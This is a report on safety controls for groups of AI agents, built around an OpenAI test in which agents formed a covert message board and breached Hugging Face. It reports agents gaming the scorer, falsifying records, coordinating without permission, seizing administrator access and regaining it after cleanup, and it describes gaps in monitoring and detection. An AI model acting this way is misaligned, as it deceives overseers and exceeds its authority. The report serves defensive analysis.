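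More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set, and they were mainly looking for a way to fool the test's automated scorer.

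OpenAI ran the test with sandboxes, network restrictions and security alerts. The test was meant to measure what the models could do, so OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous requests. It also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but had used them mostly on internal coding agents and not on research tests like this one. OpenAI reports that its staff and tools still detected several signs of trouble.

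| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the download service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The service had failed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
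| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and found its link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen agents using a message board at least twice before the attack. The leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. More alerts would have helped little if the people receiving them still let the test continue.

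The repair in early July fixed the service, but the agents still tended to look for one another. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, they set up a new board in the rebuilt service. OpenAI believes its models picked up this habit in training, as a side effect of practising with an official tool for working together.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI learned of its role a week later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and was told it already had.

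Shutting everything down took more than a week. On 20 July, responders blocked the test, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, they had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

The two investigations deserve different amounts of trust. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only about a week. OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside their scope, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company.

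### What OpenAI changed

By late August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on who decides to stop a test, with unauthorised coordination between agents as one of the triggers.

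The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule also looks fast enough. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern, so a pause should come within about an hour. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. However, every alert that staff cannot explain in time will now interrupt legitimate work.

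OpenAI's tests of two per-agent controls offer some support for securing each agent separately. The company says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also ran preliminary tests on some of the agents' records using auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

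These results are less convincing than they sound, because OpenAI ran the tests after it knew what had happened and gives no false-alarm rate for either control. A monitor that reads one agent at a time may also overlook the first signs of a group forming. In one of the earliest messages, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone could upload a missing file. Such a request is alarming only if the agent should not know that other agents exist.

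### Joining the records of several agents

To see what a group is doing, a monitor has to combine the agents' separate logs. The simplest way is to give each task a number and have the software attach it to every message, tool call and sub-agent that belongs to the task. Suppose the combined record for claim 318 reads as follows:

- 10:02: the triage agent asks a records agent to update the customer's bank account.
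- 10:04: the records agent changes the account.
- 10:05: the triage agent approves the claim.
- 10:07: the payment agent prepares to pay $4,000 to the new account.

Each step is routine, so a monitor that watched only the payment agent would see an ordinary payment. If the account on a claim changes, a rule that covers the whole sequence can hold any later payment on that claim until a person has called the customer. This is an interaction control, because it connects one agent's action with another's. Such a rule is inexpensive and predictable, but it catches only the sequences that someone anticipated.

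The records have to be detailed enough to link together. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identity, because two copies of the same agent may otherwise be indistinguishable in the log. The records also need a time for each action. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues lacked these times, so the investigators had to estimate them. Missing times are inconvenient when reconstructing a failure, but they prevent a live monitor from checking the order of events.

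Linking records by task number would not have revealed the group at OpenAI, because its agents had separate tasks. A monitor also has to link records by shared resource, for example by listing every agent that wrote to a folder and every agent that later read from it. Reid and colleagues point to Docent, a tool for searching, grouping and summarising agents' traces, which could help people explore such records. Somebody still has to decide which shared resources to record.

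### Looking for unusual patterns of influence

Joined records can be turned into a graph in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from one agent to another that reads its message, uses its file or accepts its task. The insurer's graph might normally have an arrow from the triage agent to the payment agent and few other arrows. If the triage agent started assigning work to thirty agents in other departments, the change would stand out in the graph even if every message looked harmless.

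Agents that should be isolated should not communicate at all, so OpenAI would have needed only a simple rule that raised an alarm when one agent read something another had written. When agents are supposed to communicate, the monitoring software has to learn what communication is normal, which is harder because the normal pattern changes with the work.

Researchers have built several detectors that pick out harmful agents. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and SentinelNet, described by Yang and colleagues, use the structure of communication, the content of messages or an agent's history with its peers. SAIGuard acts earlier. It predicts how a message would change the receiving agent and blocks the message before delivery if the change looks harmful.

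A detector's position determines what it can find. A detector that monitors a single agent and its neighbours can use detailed records but misses patterns elsewhere. A central detector covers the whole graph, often in less detail, and needs complete logs that agents cannot alter. It also gathers a lot of sensitive information in one place.

Most tests of multi-agent security are too simple to show how well such detectors would work in a case like OpenAI's. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 42 kept the same agents throughout, and the other two let agents start only a limited number of new ones. The number of agents on the message board at OpenAI grew from one to about 1,200 in five days. Yang and colleagues also list the lack of comparable performance measures as an unsolved problem in the field, so published scores are of little use for judging which detector is better.

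False alarms are a particular problem early on, when stopping a group would do the most good. Suppose 50 of 20,000 agents have found a message board, and a monitor flags 90% of these agents and 1% of the others. It raises 45 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so fewer than one in five alerts is correct. Checking all the alerts at three minutes each would take about 12 hours.

Software can help by grouping related alerts. If the 45 correct alerts all involve unusual files in the same service, it can present them to a reviewer as one case. But the grouping has to be more specific than the service alone. Agents at OpenAI also used the service legitimately to install software, so grouping only by service would have put many of the false alarms in the same case.

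The Hugging Face investigation suggests how uncertain such detection can be, although it used AI models to search records afterwards rather than testing a live monitor. Some agents had tried to make their records look better to the scorer, so Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for falsified entries. They found small falsifications in about 7% of transcripts, but the search missed several cases that they discovered by other means. When they looked for agents that had merely shown an interest in falsifying records, the share was at least 20% under a narrow definition and about 50% under looser ones.

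### How much people can review

Monitoring helps only if someone can deal with the alerts. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, and software sends 1% of these actions to a person for review. That makes 6,000 actions and 60 reviews an hour. If each review takes three minutes, the company needs three people working without a break. To cover nights and weekends, it would need about 13 people on 40-hour weeks.

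With only two reviewers, the company could handle 40 cases an hour, and the queue would grow by 20. After an eight-hour day, the queue would hold 160 cases, and the newest would wait four hours. Reviewers under this pressure tend to speed up. Reid and colleagues warn that people come to trust automated output too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually approve them by reflex. Over time they may also lose the skills to spot errors. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people.

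Risk tiers like those at Dayos reduce reviewers' load by sending them only actions that are costly, irreversible, unusual or visible outside the company. If 40 of the 60 hourly cases were low-risk, one reviewer could handle the other 20. But tiers that judge each action separately can miss the combined effect of a group's actions. If the insurer approves refunds under $50 automatically, its agents could pay out 200 refunds of $40, or $8,000, without anyone reviewing them. The insurer should also send cases to a person once the day's refunds pass a set total.

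Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. In this example, two reviewers could support about 133 agents, so the software would pause the other 67, starting with those doing the least urgent work. This is a group control because whether one agent may continue depends on how many cases the others have produced. It is unpopular because it limits the agents to the speed of their reviewers.

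A short queue does not prove that the reviews are good. The company can test them by deliberately adding mistakes, called seeded errors, to the queue. The software has to block these seeded actions even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the best estimate is that they catch 80% of such errors, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what people catch under normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time.

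A test of how well reviewers oversee a group of agents should include some seeded errors that reviewers can find only by comparing several records, like the changed bank account in claim 318. Otherwise the test shows only that reviewers can spot a single agent's mistakes. Reviewers also need the authority to pause a task, withdraw an agent's access or undo its work.

AI reviewers could take over some of this work, but the Hugging Face investigation shows their limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Without AI they could have reviewed almost none of this material in time, so they relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in computing credits on this and other analyses, or roughly $300 per transcript. The AI analysts made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and often adopted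 the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Stopping agents that have started others

If the insurer stops an orchestrator, its sub-agents may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down sends a stop message to its sub-agents, and they pass it on to theirs. This fails if the orchestrator has crashed or an agent doesn't act on the message. It is safer for the software that starts the agents to record which agent started which, and to directly stop every agent below the orchestrator.

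Expiring permissions provide a backup if the software renews them only while the original task is still active. Suppose an orchestrator with 50 sub-agents crashes, and each sub-agent can take 30 actions an hour. Together, the sub-agents could take up to 1,500 more actions if their permissions last an hour, or up to 250 if they last ten minutes. Shorter periods limit the damage further, but a brief fault in the renewal system could then halt every agent in the company.

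Stopping each agent after a fixed time, even if its task is unfinished, also helps. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a problem, the more likely they were to explore their sandbox and join the message board. But a time limit would also cut short some legitimate tasks that are difficult.

None of these methods would have found every agent involved at OpenAI. The agents belonged to separate tests and had no common orchestrator, so stopping one would not have stopped the others. Responders needed to halt everything that used a certain model or ran a certain test. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can do this by workload, type of agent or type of test, as well as a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

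Stopping the agents does not undo what they have done. After a shutdown, a company also has to find the files, accounts, credentials and scheduled jobs that the agents created. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the download service and used it to regain administrator access. Yang and colleagues point out that research on defences measures recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

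A company that stops its agents may also have to repair unfinished work. If an insurer stops its agents after one marks a claim as paid but before another sends the money, the customer will be left waiting. If the company saves the state of a task at regular points, it can return to the last consistent state, but it cannot recall an email or a completed bank transfer this way.

### Limits on numbers and spending

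A limit on how many sub-agents each agent may start doesn't cap the total, which is the same weakness as in the purchasing agents' separate request limits. If every agent may start five others, for up to three levels, one orchestrator can lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents without any agent breaking its limit. A cap of 50 for the whole task prevents this. The company also has to decide whether to cap the number running at once or the total number started, since under the first kind of cap an orchestrator could still run hundreds of agents in batches of 50.

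A cap on sub-agents would not have helped OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents itself. It could instead have split them into groups of, for example, 100, each with its own copy of the download service. A message board in one copy could then have connected at most 100 agents, unless they found another route between copies.

Spending, like the number of agents, needs a limit for the whole task. If an orchestrator starts 50 sub-agents and each may spend $100, together they can spend $5,000. If they instead share one $1,000 budget for the original task, starting more sub-agents doesn't raise the limit. An orchestrator that restarts after a failure continues with what is left instead of receiving another $1,000.

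The software has to reserve money before an agent spends it. Otherwise two agents could both see a balance of $80 and each spend $60. Keeping the $100 limit for each agent alongside the task budget also helps, because it prevents one faulty agent from using up the whole amount. Ten agents could still exhaust the budget and leave the other 40 unable to finish, but a company may prefer that to an unexpected bill for $5,000.

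The same method can limit tool calls, computing time or messages to customers. Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers that stop agents when they act too fast or use too many resources, but acknowledge that setting the thresholds is not straightforward. A threshold that is too low interrupts normal work, while one that is too high may allow serious damage before the breaker stops the agents.

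### How mature these controls are

Controls on single agents are more developed than most controls on groups. The main exception is a shared spending limit, which needs little more than ordinary accounting. No outside organisation appears to have measured how well any of these controls works in a running multi-agent system.

| Control | Kind | Maturity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring each agent's reasoning and actions | Per-agent | Shipped, for example in Codex's auto-review | No false-alarm rate from OpenAI's tests on the incident |
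| Rules for sequences of actions across agents | Interaction | Tools for joining and searching records have shipped | Companies must write the rules and record the links |
| Anomaly detection on graphs of influence | Group | Prototyped | Few tests in which agents join or leave |
| Reviewer capacity limits | Group | Proposed | No measured effect on the errors that reviewers miss |
| Seeded errors | Tests the reviewers | Proposed | Few known examples of errors that span several agents |
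| Shutdown passed to sub-agents | Interaction | Proposed | Does not reach agents without a common orchestrator |
| Halting all agents of one type | Group | In development at OpenAI | Not yet available for emergencies |
| Expiring permissions | Per-agent, unless renewal depends on the task | Shipped | Companies must tie renewal to the original task |
| Cap on the number of agents per task | Group | Proposed as a general requirement | No accepted way to choose the number |
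| Shared task budget | Group | Simple to build within one platform | Does not cover spending on other platforms |

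## Whether a group can be tested before use and its failures traced afterwards

A company that connects several agents needs evidence that they work together before it relies on them, and a way to find out what went wrong if they fail. Testing each agent separately provides little of that evidence. Suppose the insurer's triage agent resends a claim if the payment agent has not confirmed it within a minute, and the payment agent pays every valid claim it receives. Both agents pass their own tests, but when a slow response from the bank delays the confirmation past a minute, the triage agent resends the claim and the customer is paid twice.

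To find this fault, the insurer has to run the agents together in a closed environment, set up as it will deploy them, with their tools and memory. Reid and colleagues add that failures between agents often take several rounds of interaction to develop, so tests of single questions and answers will generally miss them.

### Comparing the same task with and without the link

A test of the whole group can show that it fails, but not whether the link between the agents contributed to the failure. To find that out, evaluators have to run the same task with and without the link. The table gives invented results for a claim form that contains a hidden instruction. In the runs without the link, the payment agent reads the same text from a web form.

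| Attack succeeds without the link | Attack succeeds with the link | Likely role of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | None: the payment agent has an ordinary weakness |
| 4% | 8% | It makes an existing weakness worse |
| 0% | 8% | It may create the failure |

Without the first column, all three cases look the same, although the first needs a better payment agent and the other two need a control on the handoff. Everything else has to stay constant, because if the linked version also uses a different model, the difference may come from the model.

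Some failures, such as collusion, have no single-agent version, so evaluators vary a relationship within the group instead. Yang and colleagues describe MESA, a study that tests which communication links matter by removing or masking individual links. When an attack is split into fragments, evaluators should compare each fragment alone with all the fragments together.

### What 44 published evaluations measure

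The audit by Yang and colleagues showed that most published evaluations leave these comparisons out. Of the 44 works in the audit, 42 test an attack or failure, and 16 of those 42 also test a defence. The remaining two works measure privacy without an attacker.

Only 18 of the 44 give the exact number of agents, and 32 identify the models. Ten use deception games or negotiations, and many others use artificial tasks with fixed roles. Almost all keep the same agents throughout, so they show little about how an agent joins a group, gains its trust or loses access.

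Thirteen works calculate an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same event. If planted text enters one agent's output in 60 of 100 runs, reaches a second agent in 30 and causes a payment in 6, the rate could be 60%, 30% or 6%. A defence that halved the first figure but left the last unchanged would look effective by the first measure but would not reduce the number of payments. Yang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to say exactly what they count, and to measure each stage when they make claims about how an attack spreads.

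A company would also struggle to reuse these tests on its own agents. Of the 44 works, 39 compare at least two conditions, but each comparison is built into its own study. Even the benchmarks designed to be extended use different formats for tasks, attacks and traces, so moving a test to another system requires extra software.

### What a thorough test costs

The number of combinations grows quickly. If the insurer has six agents and is considering three configurations for each, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible groups. Language models do not behave the same way every time, so the insurer might run each group 20 times, or 14,580 runs in total. At $2 a run, the tests would cost about $29,000, and the insurer may have to repeat them whenever a model changes.

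Even if all 20 of a group's runs succeed, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Software testers often save effort by choosing configurations that together include every *pair* of settings. Here 18 groups are enough, which reduces the test to 360 runs. But any three agents have 27 possible combinations of settings, so 18 groups cannot include them all. The test could therefore miss a fault that occurs only when three agents each have a particular setting.

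Once the insurer has chosen one group, it can concentrate its runs there. A group that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. At 10,000 claims a month, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 failures. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Comparing two versions of the group also takes many runs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 8% in the earlier table would require about 550 runs with the link and 550 without it.

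These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Resetting the agents' memory before each run makes the runs independent, but hides failures that build up over weeks. Reid and colleagues list further difficulties: agents adapt to one another, the links between them may change after deployment, and it is not always clear where the system being tested ends. They conclude that current methods rely on simplified simulations and leave a wide gap between what evaluators test and what happens in use.

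### Staged deployment

One response is to collect some of the evidence during limited use. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then expanding as trust in the controls grows. The insurer could first run the agents on old claims with the payment tool disconnected, then let them pay claims under $200 with a daily limit, and later raise the limit or add agents. This would test the agents on real claims, which are more varied than simulated ones, while limiting the money lost to mistakes.

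Staging is less effective against failures that appear only in large groups. A month without failures among five agents is weak evidence of how 500 will behave. For example, a trial with five agents could not have shown how OpenAI's test agents would organise once about 1,200 of them had found the same message board.

It may still help with approving agents for use. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of what a system will do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues say that many agent systems never get past the experimental phase for this reason. They suggest that companies could approve an agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, or build up evidence over time as they would with an apprentice, although an apprentice, unlike an agent, can be held answerable for mistakes.

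### Injecting faults at handoffs

Evaluators do not have to wait for rare faults to occur. Netflix's Chaos Monkey deliberately shut down parts of a running service to see whether the rest could cope, and researchers now do the same with agents. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults at handoffs, memory, tools and outside services, then measuring whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. For the insurer, a test plan might begin like this:

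| Injected fault | What the group should do |
|---|---|
| The payment agent's confirmation arrives ten minutes late | Pay the claim once |
| The payment agent stops halfway through a payment | Check with the bank before trying again |
| The amount changes from $400 to $4,000 between agents | Notice the mismatch with the original claim |
| Two assessors' reports contradict each other | Ask a person |

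The first test would expose the double payment. It would also be easy to run, because the insurer can force the delay instead of waiting for the bank to respond slowly.

Prototype tools exist for testing a group of agents before use and tracing its failures. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can delay a handoff, for example from a planning agent to a coding agent, and mark the fault in the trace so that evaluators can follow its effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injects communication faults and compares the results with matched runs to check for silent failures, among other things. *MA-Mesh* (2026) stops agents mid-task, disturbs their prompts and interferes with their inputs and outputs, separately and in combination, to test a design meant to repair itself.

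Evaluators can also use injected faults to test diagnosis, because they already know the cause of each failure. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 traces from five multi-agent systems, covering ten types of fault, along with matching fault-free runs. It concludes that specialised detectors are needed, including ones that compare a faulty run with a normal one.

The main weakness is that someone has to think of the faults. Stopping an agent or delaying a message is easy. It is harder to produce, on demand, a plausible, well-written summary that is slightly wrong, and this may be a more typical mistake for a language model.

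### Why a failed run is hard to explain

When a group fails, the company may be unable to say why. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures with missing records, failures with complete records but a decisive step that is hard to find, and failures with no decisive step.

Missing records are the easiest of these to fix. Many logs contain only what each agent wrote, not what it had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fuller records help, using 220 failed runs. An AI agent that inspected the logs found the step that caused the failure in 17% of cases when it had only the agents' outputs. It found 30% when it also had their inputs and details of the system, and 33% when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step. In these tests it knew the correct answer to the original task, and without that answer the results were a few percentage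 points lower.

So a company should record what each agent received as well as what it sent. Even then, the method missed about two thirds of the decisive steps. The difficulty also arises with single agents. One of the three systems was a single coding agent, and the method did about as well on its 44 failures (29.6%) as on those of the two multi-agent systems (30.6% and 30.8%). Much of the problem seems to be that long traces are hard to interpret, whether one agent or several produced them.

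### How well software finds the decisive step

The best-known test of how well failures can be traced is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems and describe in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Among the automated methods tested, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the decisive mistake occurred.

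Later methods do much better. The table shows the step accuracy reported in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). The "generated" systems were assembled automatically for each task. The "hand-built" system is Magentic-One, which has longer traces.

| Method | Model | Generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
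| Whole log in one prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6% | 22.4% |
| A2P | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

In the last method, one AI agent turns the log into a graph that shows which parts of an agent's work later agents reused. A second agent starts near the visible failure and works backwards, much as engineers do when they debug software. It blames an earlier step only if it can confirm from the original log that the error came from there. This method improved on using the plain log by about nine percentage points for the generated systems.

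The results for the hand-built system are less certain. A score of 29.3% is 17 correct answers out of 58, so the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 42%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 with ordinary prompting, or 11 of 28 traces. These samples are too small to show which method is best on long traces.

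Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the right one in 84% of the generated cases. This result is less useful than it sounds, because those traces average nine steps and a window of three steps on either side can cover seven of them.

A small model's internal activations may contain information about the decisive step that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model. The classifier found the decisive step in 47.6% of the generated cases, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. But the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, so it may partly have learned where mistakes usually occur in a trace.

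Purpose-built models can trace failures with fewer resources than prompting a large model. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to encode the text of each step, and reports better results on Who&When than methods based on language models, while using far fewer resources. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 63.3% of cases and the right agent in 81.0% on another benchmark, TracerTraj. Software produced TracerTraj's labels, so they are less reliable than expert labels, and the scores cannot be compared with those on Who&When.

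### When there is no single culprit

Accuracy may be low partly because the tests ask for one right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 traces. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst blamed an agent for not searching the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model, these matched the experts' various explanations well. But several guesses have more chances to match several accepted answers, so this result does not show that a model can pick out the one step to fix.

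Benchmarks differ in which agent they hold responsible for a failure. If the triage agent misreads an amount and a reviewer agent fails to notice, Who&When would attribute the failure to the triage agent, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the reviewer, because the group could still have recovered until the reviewer missed the error. Both answers are useful, but they lead to different repairs.

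Other failures have no decisive step under either definition. In the earlier example, ten purchasing agents together sent 1,000 requests a minute to a server that could handle 500. Stopping any one of them would have left 900, still too many, so any method that blames a single agent will give a wrong answer. Reid and colleagues say that such harm can only be attributed to the agents as a group. They recommend deciding in advance which people are accountable for the system, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

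*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even detailed records can lend false support to a mistaken diagnosis. A company should therefore check an automated diagnosis before relying on it, for example by replaying the run from the suspected step with and without the correction. One successful corrected replay is weak evidence, because the group might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. If 18 of 20 corrected replays succeed and only 5 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the diagnosis is much more convincing.

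### Repairing what the agents share

Finding the cause does not undo the damage, especially if the agents share a memory. Suppose that at 10:00 the triage agent saves a false note: "Repairs by Harbour Motors need no assessor." By 15:00, the insurer's agents have handled 400 claims, 12 of which relied on the note.

The insurer could restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system's state) from 9:55. Reid and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints during long tasks for this purpose. Restoring this one removes the note, but also the work on 388 unaffected claims. If the insurer keeps checkpoints for a week and discovers the problem after a month, it has no clean copy left.

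The agents also have to return to the same point in time. If the insurer restores the triage agent to its 9:55 state but doesn't restore the payment agent, the triage agent may resend a claim that the payment agent paid at 10:30. Restoring all the agents to a consistent point is a group control that goes beyond the per-agent control of saving each agent's state. The restoration must not change the record of payments, because the money has already left the bank.

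The alternative is to repair only what the note affected. Yang and colleagues describe the parts of such a recovery, which in this case would look like this:

1. Find everything derived from the note, including summaries, plans and copies in agents' private memories.
2. Withdraw any permissions that agents passed on because of it, and stop sub-agents they started because of it.
3. Correct or rebuild the affected records from sources that do not depend on the note.
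4. Process the 12 claims again and check that the assessor rule now works.

This saves the other 388 claims, but only if the insurer recorded which agents read the note as well as which one wrote it. If another agent has summarised the note in a list of trusted repairers, deleting the note leaves that list in place, and an agent may later write the false rule from the list back into shared memory.

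### Five questions about a defence

Recovery is one of five things that Yang and colleagues ask about any defence of a multi-agent system. The table applies their questions to a control described earlier, the rule that the payment tool accepts only account numbers from the insurer's customer register.

| Part of the description | Question | Answer for the account rule |
|---|---|---|
| Path targeted | Which route to which harm should it block? | Text from a web page or claim form that leads to a payment to a stranger |
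| Observation | What can it see? | The account number in each payment and the label showing its source |
| Intervention | What can it change, and when? | It can block a payment before money leaves |
| Trust boundary | What has to remain trustworthy? | The register, the labels and the payment tool |
| Recovery | What can the company still do if it fails? | The rule provides nothing; the insurer has to ask the bank for the money back |

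The fourth answer shows a second route to the money. A hidden instruction could lead the triage agent to ask the records agent to change the customer's account number in the register to the attacker's. The payment tool would then accept the attacker's number because it came from the register, so the attacker could get the money even though the rule worked as designed.

Yang and colleagues identify this as a main gap in existing defences. An attack can enter through one link, persist in shared memory and gain authority through another agent, so blocking one step may leave other routes open. The insurer could require a phone call to the customer before any change to the register, but it would also have to check whether an agent can change the phone number. A fair test of a defence therefore has to look for ways around it as well as repeat the attack it was built to stop.

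Their other main gap is recovery, because containing an attack does not undo its effects. A detector may isolate a compromised agent but leave behind false notes, copied credentials and sub-agents.

### What incident reports capture

Reports of real failures could show which of these problems matter most, but public collections include only some of them. Reid and colleagues name three collections, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which record harms once they become public, mostly after deployment. The best-known cases are dramatic. A Replit coding agent deleted a live production database, and an OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director, but each of these cases involved a single agent rather than a group.

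Companies have little reason to publish the less visible failures they discover themselves. If a clerk at the insurer notices a double payment and recovers the money the same afternoon, no database will include the incident. Yet a report of it would be more useful to another company than a report of a deleted inbox, because it would show how two agents that each work properly can fail together.

A small number of published group failures is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare. The collections also cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many groups of agents ran without trouble. To help show whether groups need their own controls, a report would have to include how many agents were involved, how they were linked and whether the failure still occurred when investigators removed the link. Companies could record this for their own near misses without waiting for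 a public system.

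## Agents of different owners and the case for shared infrastructure

Most of the controls described so far require one company that can see every agent, change its software and stop it. When the insurer's payment agent deals with a repair shop's agent, neither company can do this for both. The insurer can read its own logs and test its own agents, but it has to rely on what the repair shop tells it about the shop's agent. Some researchers conclude that no single operator can supply the most important missing controls, and that companies and governments should build them jointly.

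### The argument for governing the market

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most ambitious version of this argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialised agents that delegate to one another. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend and an orchestrator writes the report. None of them could produce the analysis alone. Developers' tests might not reveal that such a network had become dangerous, because each developer tests only its own agent.

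Tomašev and colleagues' remedy is to design the market in which agents trade. Every agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, an idea for which they cite Chan and colleagues, among others. The market would keep tamper-proof records, charge agents for the burdens they place on others, and slow or halt trading in an emergency. They would also add safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and legal liability. They see an advantage over a single powerful AI, since people can observe and regulate transactions more easily than a model's internal processing.

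The AGI part of the argument has weakened because it depends on single agents staying limited. The paper reports that most models can only complete software tasks that take humans less than three hours, but by May 2026 METR had put the limit for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. One agent can therefore do more of the work that would once have required a network of agents.

Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from ordinary business problems, so the case for shared infrastructure does not depend on AGI. A company acting alone may be unable to see a failure that involves other companies' agents, may lose business if it restrains its own agents, or may profit from the failure.

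*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the outside world. The default is an undesigned market with no boundary. A closed market would be safer but less useful, because its agents could not affect anything real. Tomašev and colleagues favour a market with a few monitored connections and human approval for actions with real effects. They concede that agents could generate more requests than people can check.

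### Pricing agents that stop undercutting each other

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing or communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts 500 litres of the other's sales, it earns €120 an hour until the other matches the cut, after which both earn €80 an hour. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the first station gains €200 before prices match. If the rival uses software that responds in three minutes, the gain is only €1, so the cut is hardly worth making.

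The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from Germany. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses prices from every petrol station in the country from 2016 to 2018. The researchers could not observe which stations used pricing software, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Most of these changes came in mid-2017, when the software became widely available. Stations that adopt software may also have better managers, so they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

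The study's estimates changed between versions. The table compares an early working paper listed under Assad, the 2021 version, and the version the journal accepted. Two of the team summarised the accepted version for competition specialists (Clark and Ershov, 2023, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
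|---|---|---|
| Early working paper (Assad) | 9% | 28%, in markets with two stations |
| 2021 (Assad and colleagues) | 9% | 38%, in markets with two stations |
| Accepted version (Clark and Ershov) | 15% | Almost 40%, in markets with two or three stations |

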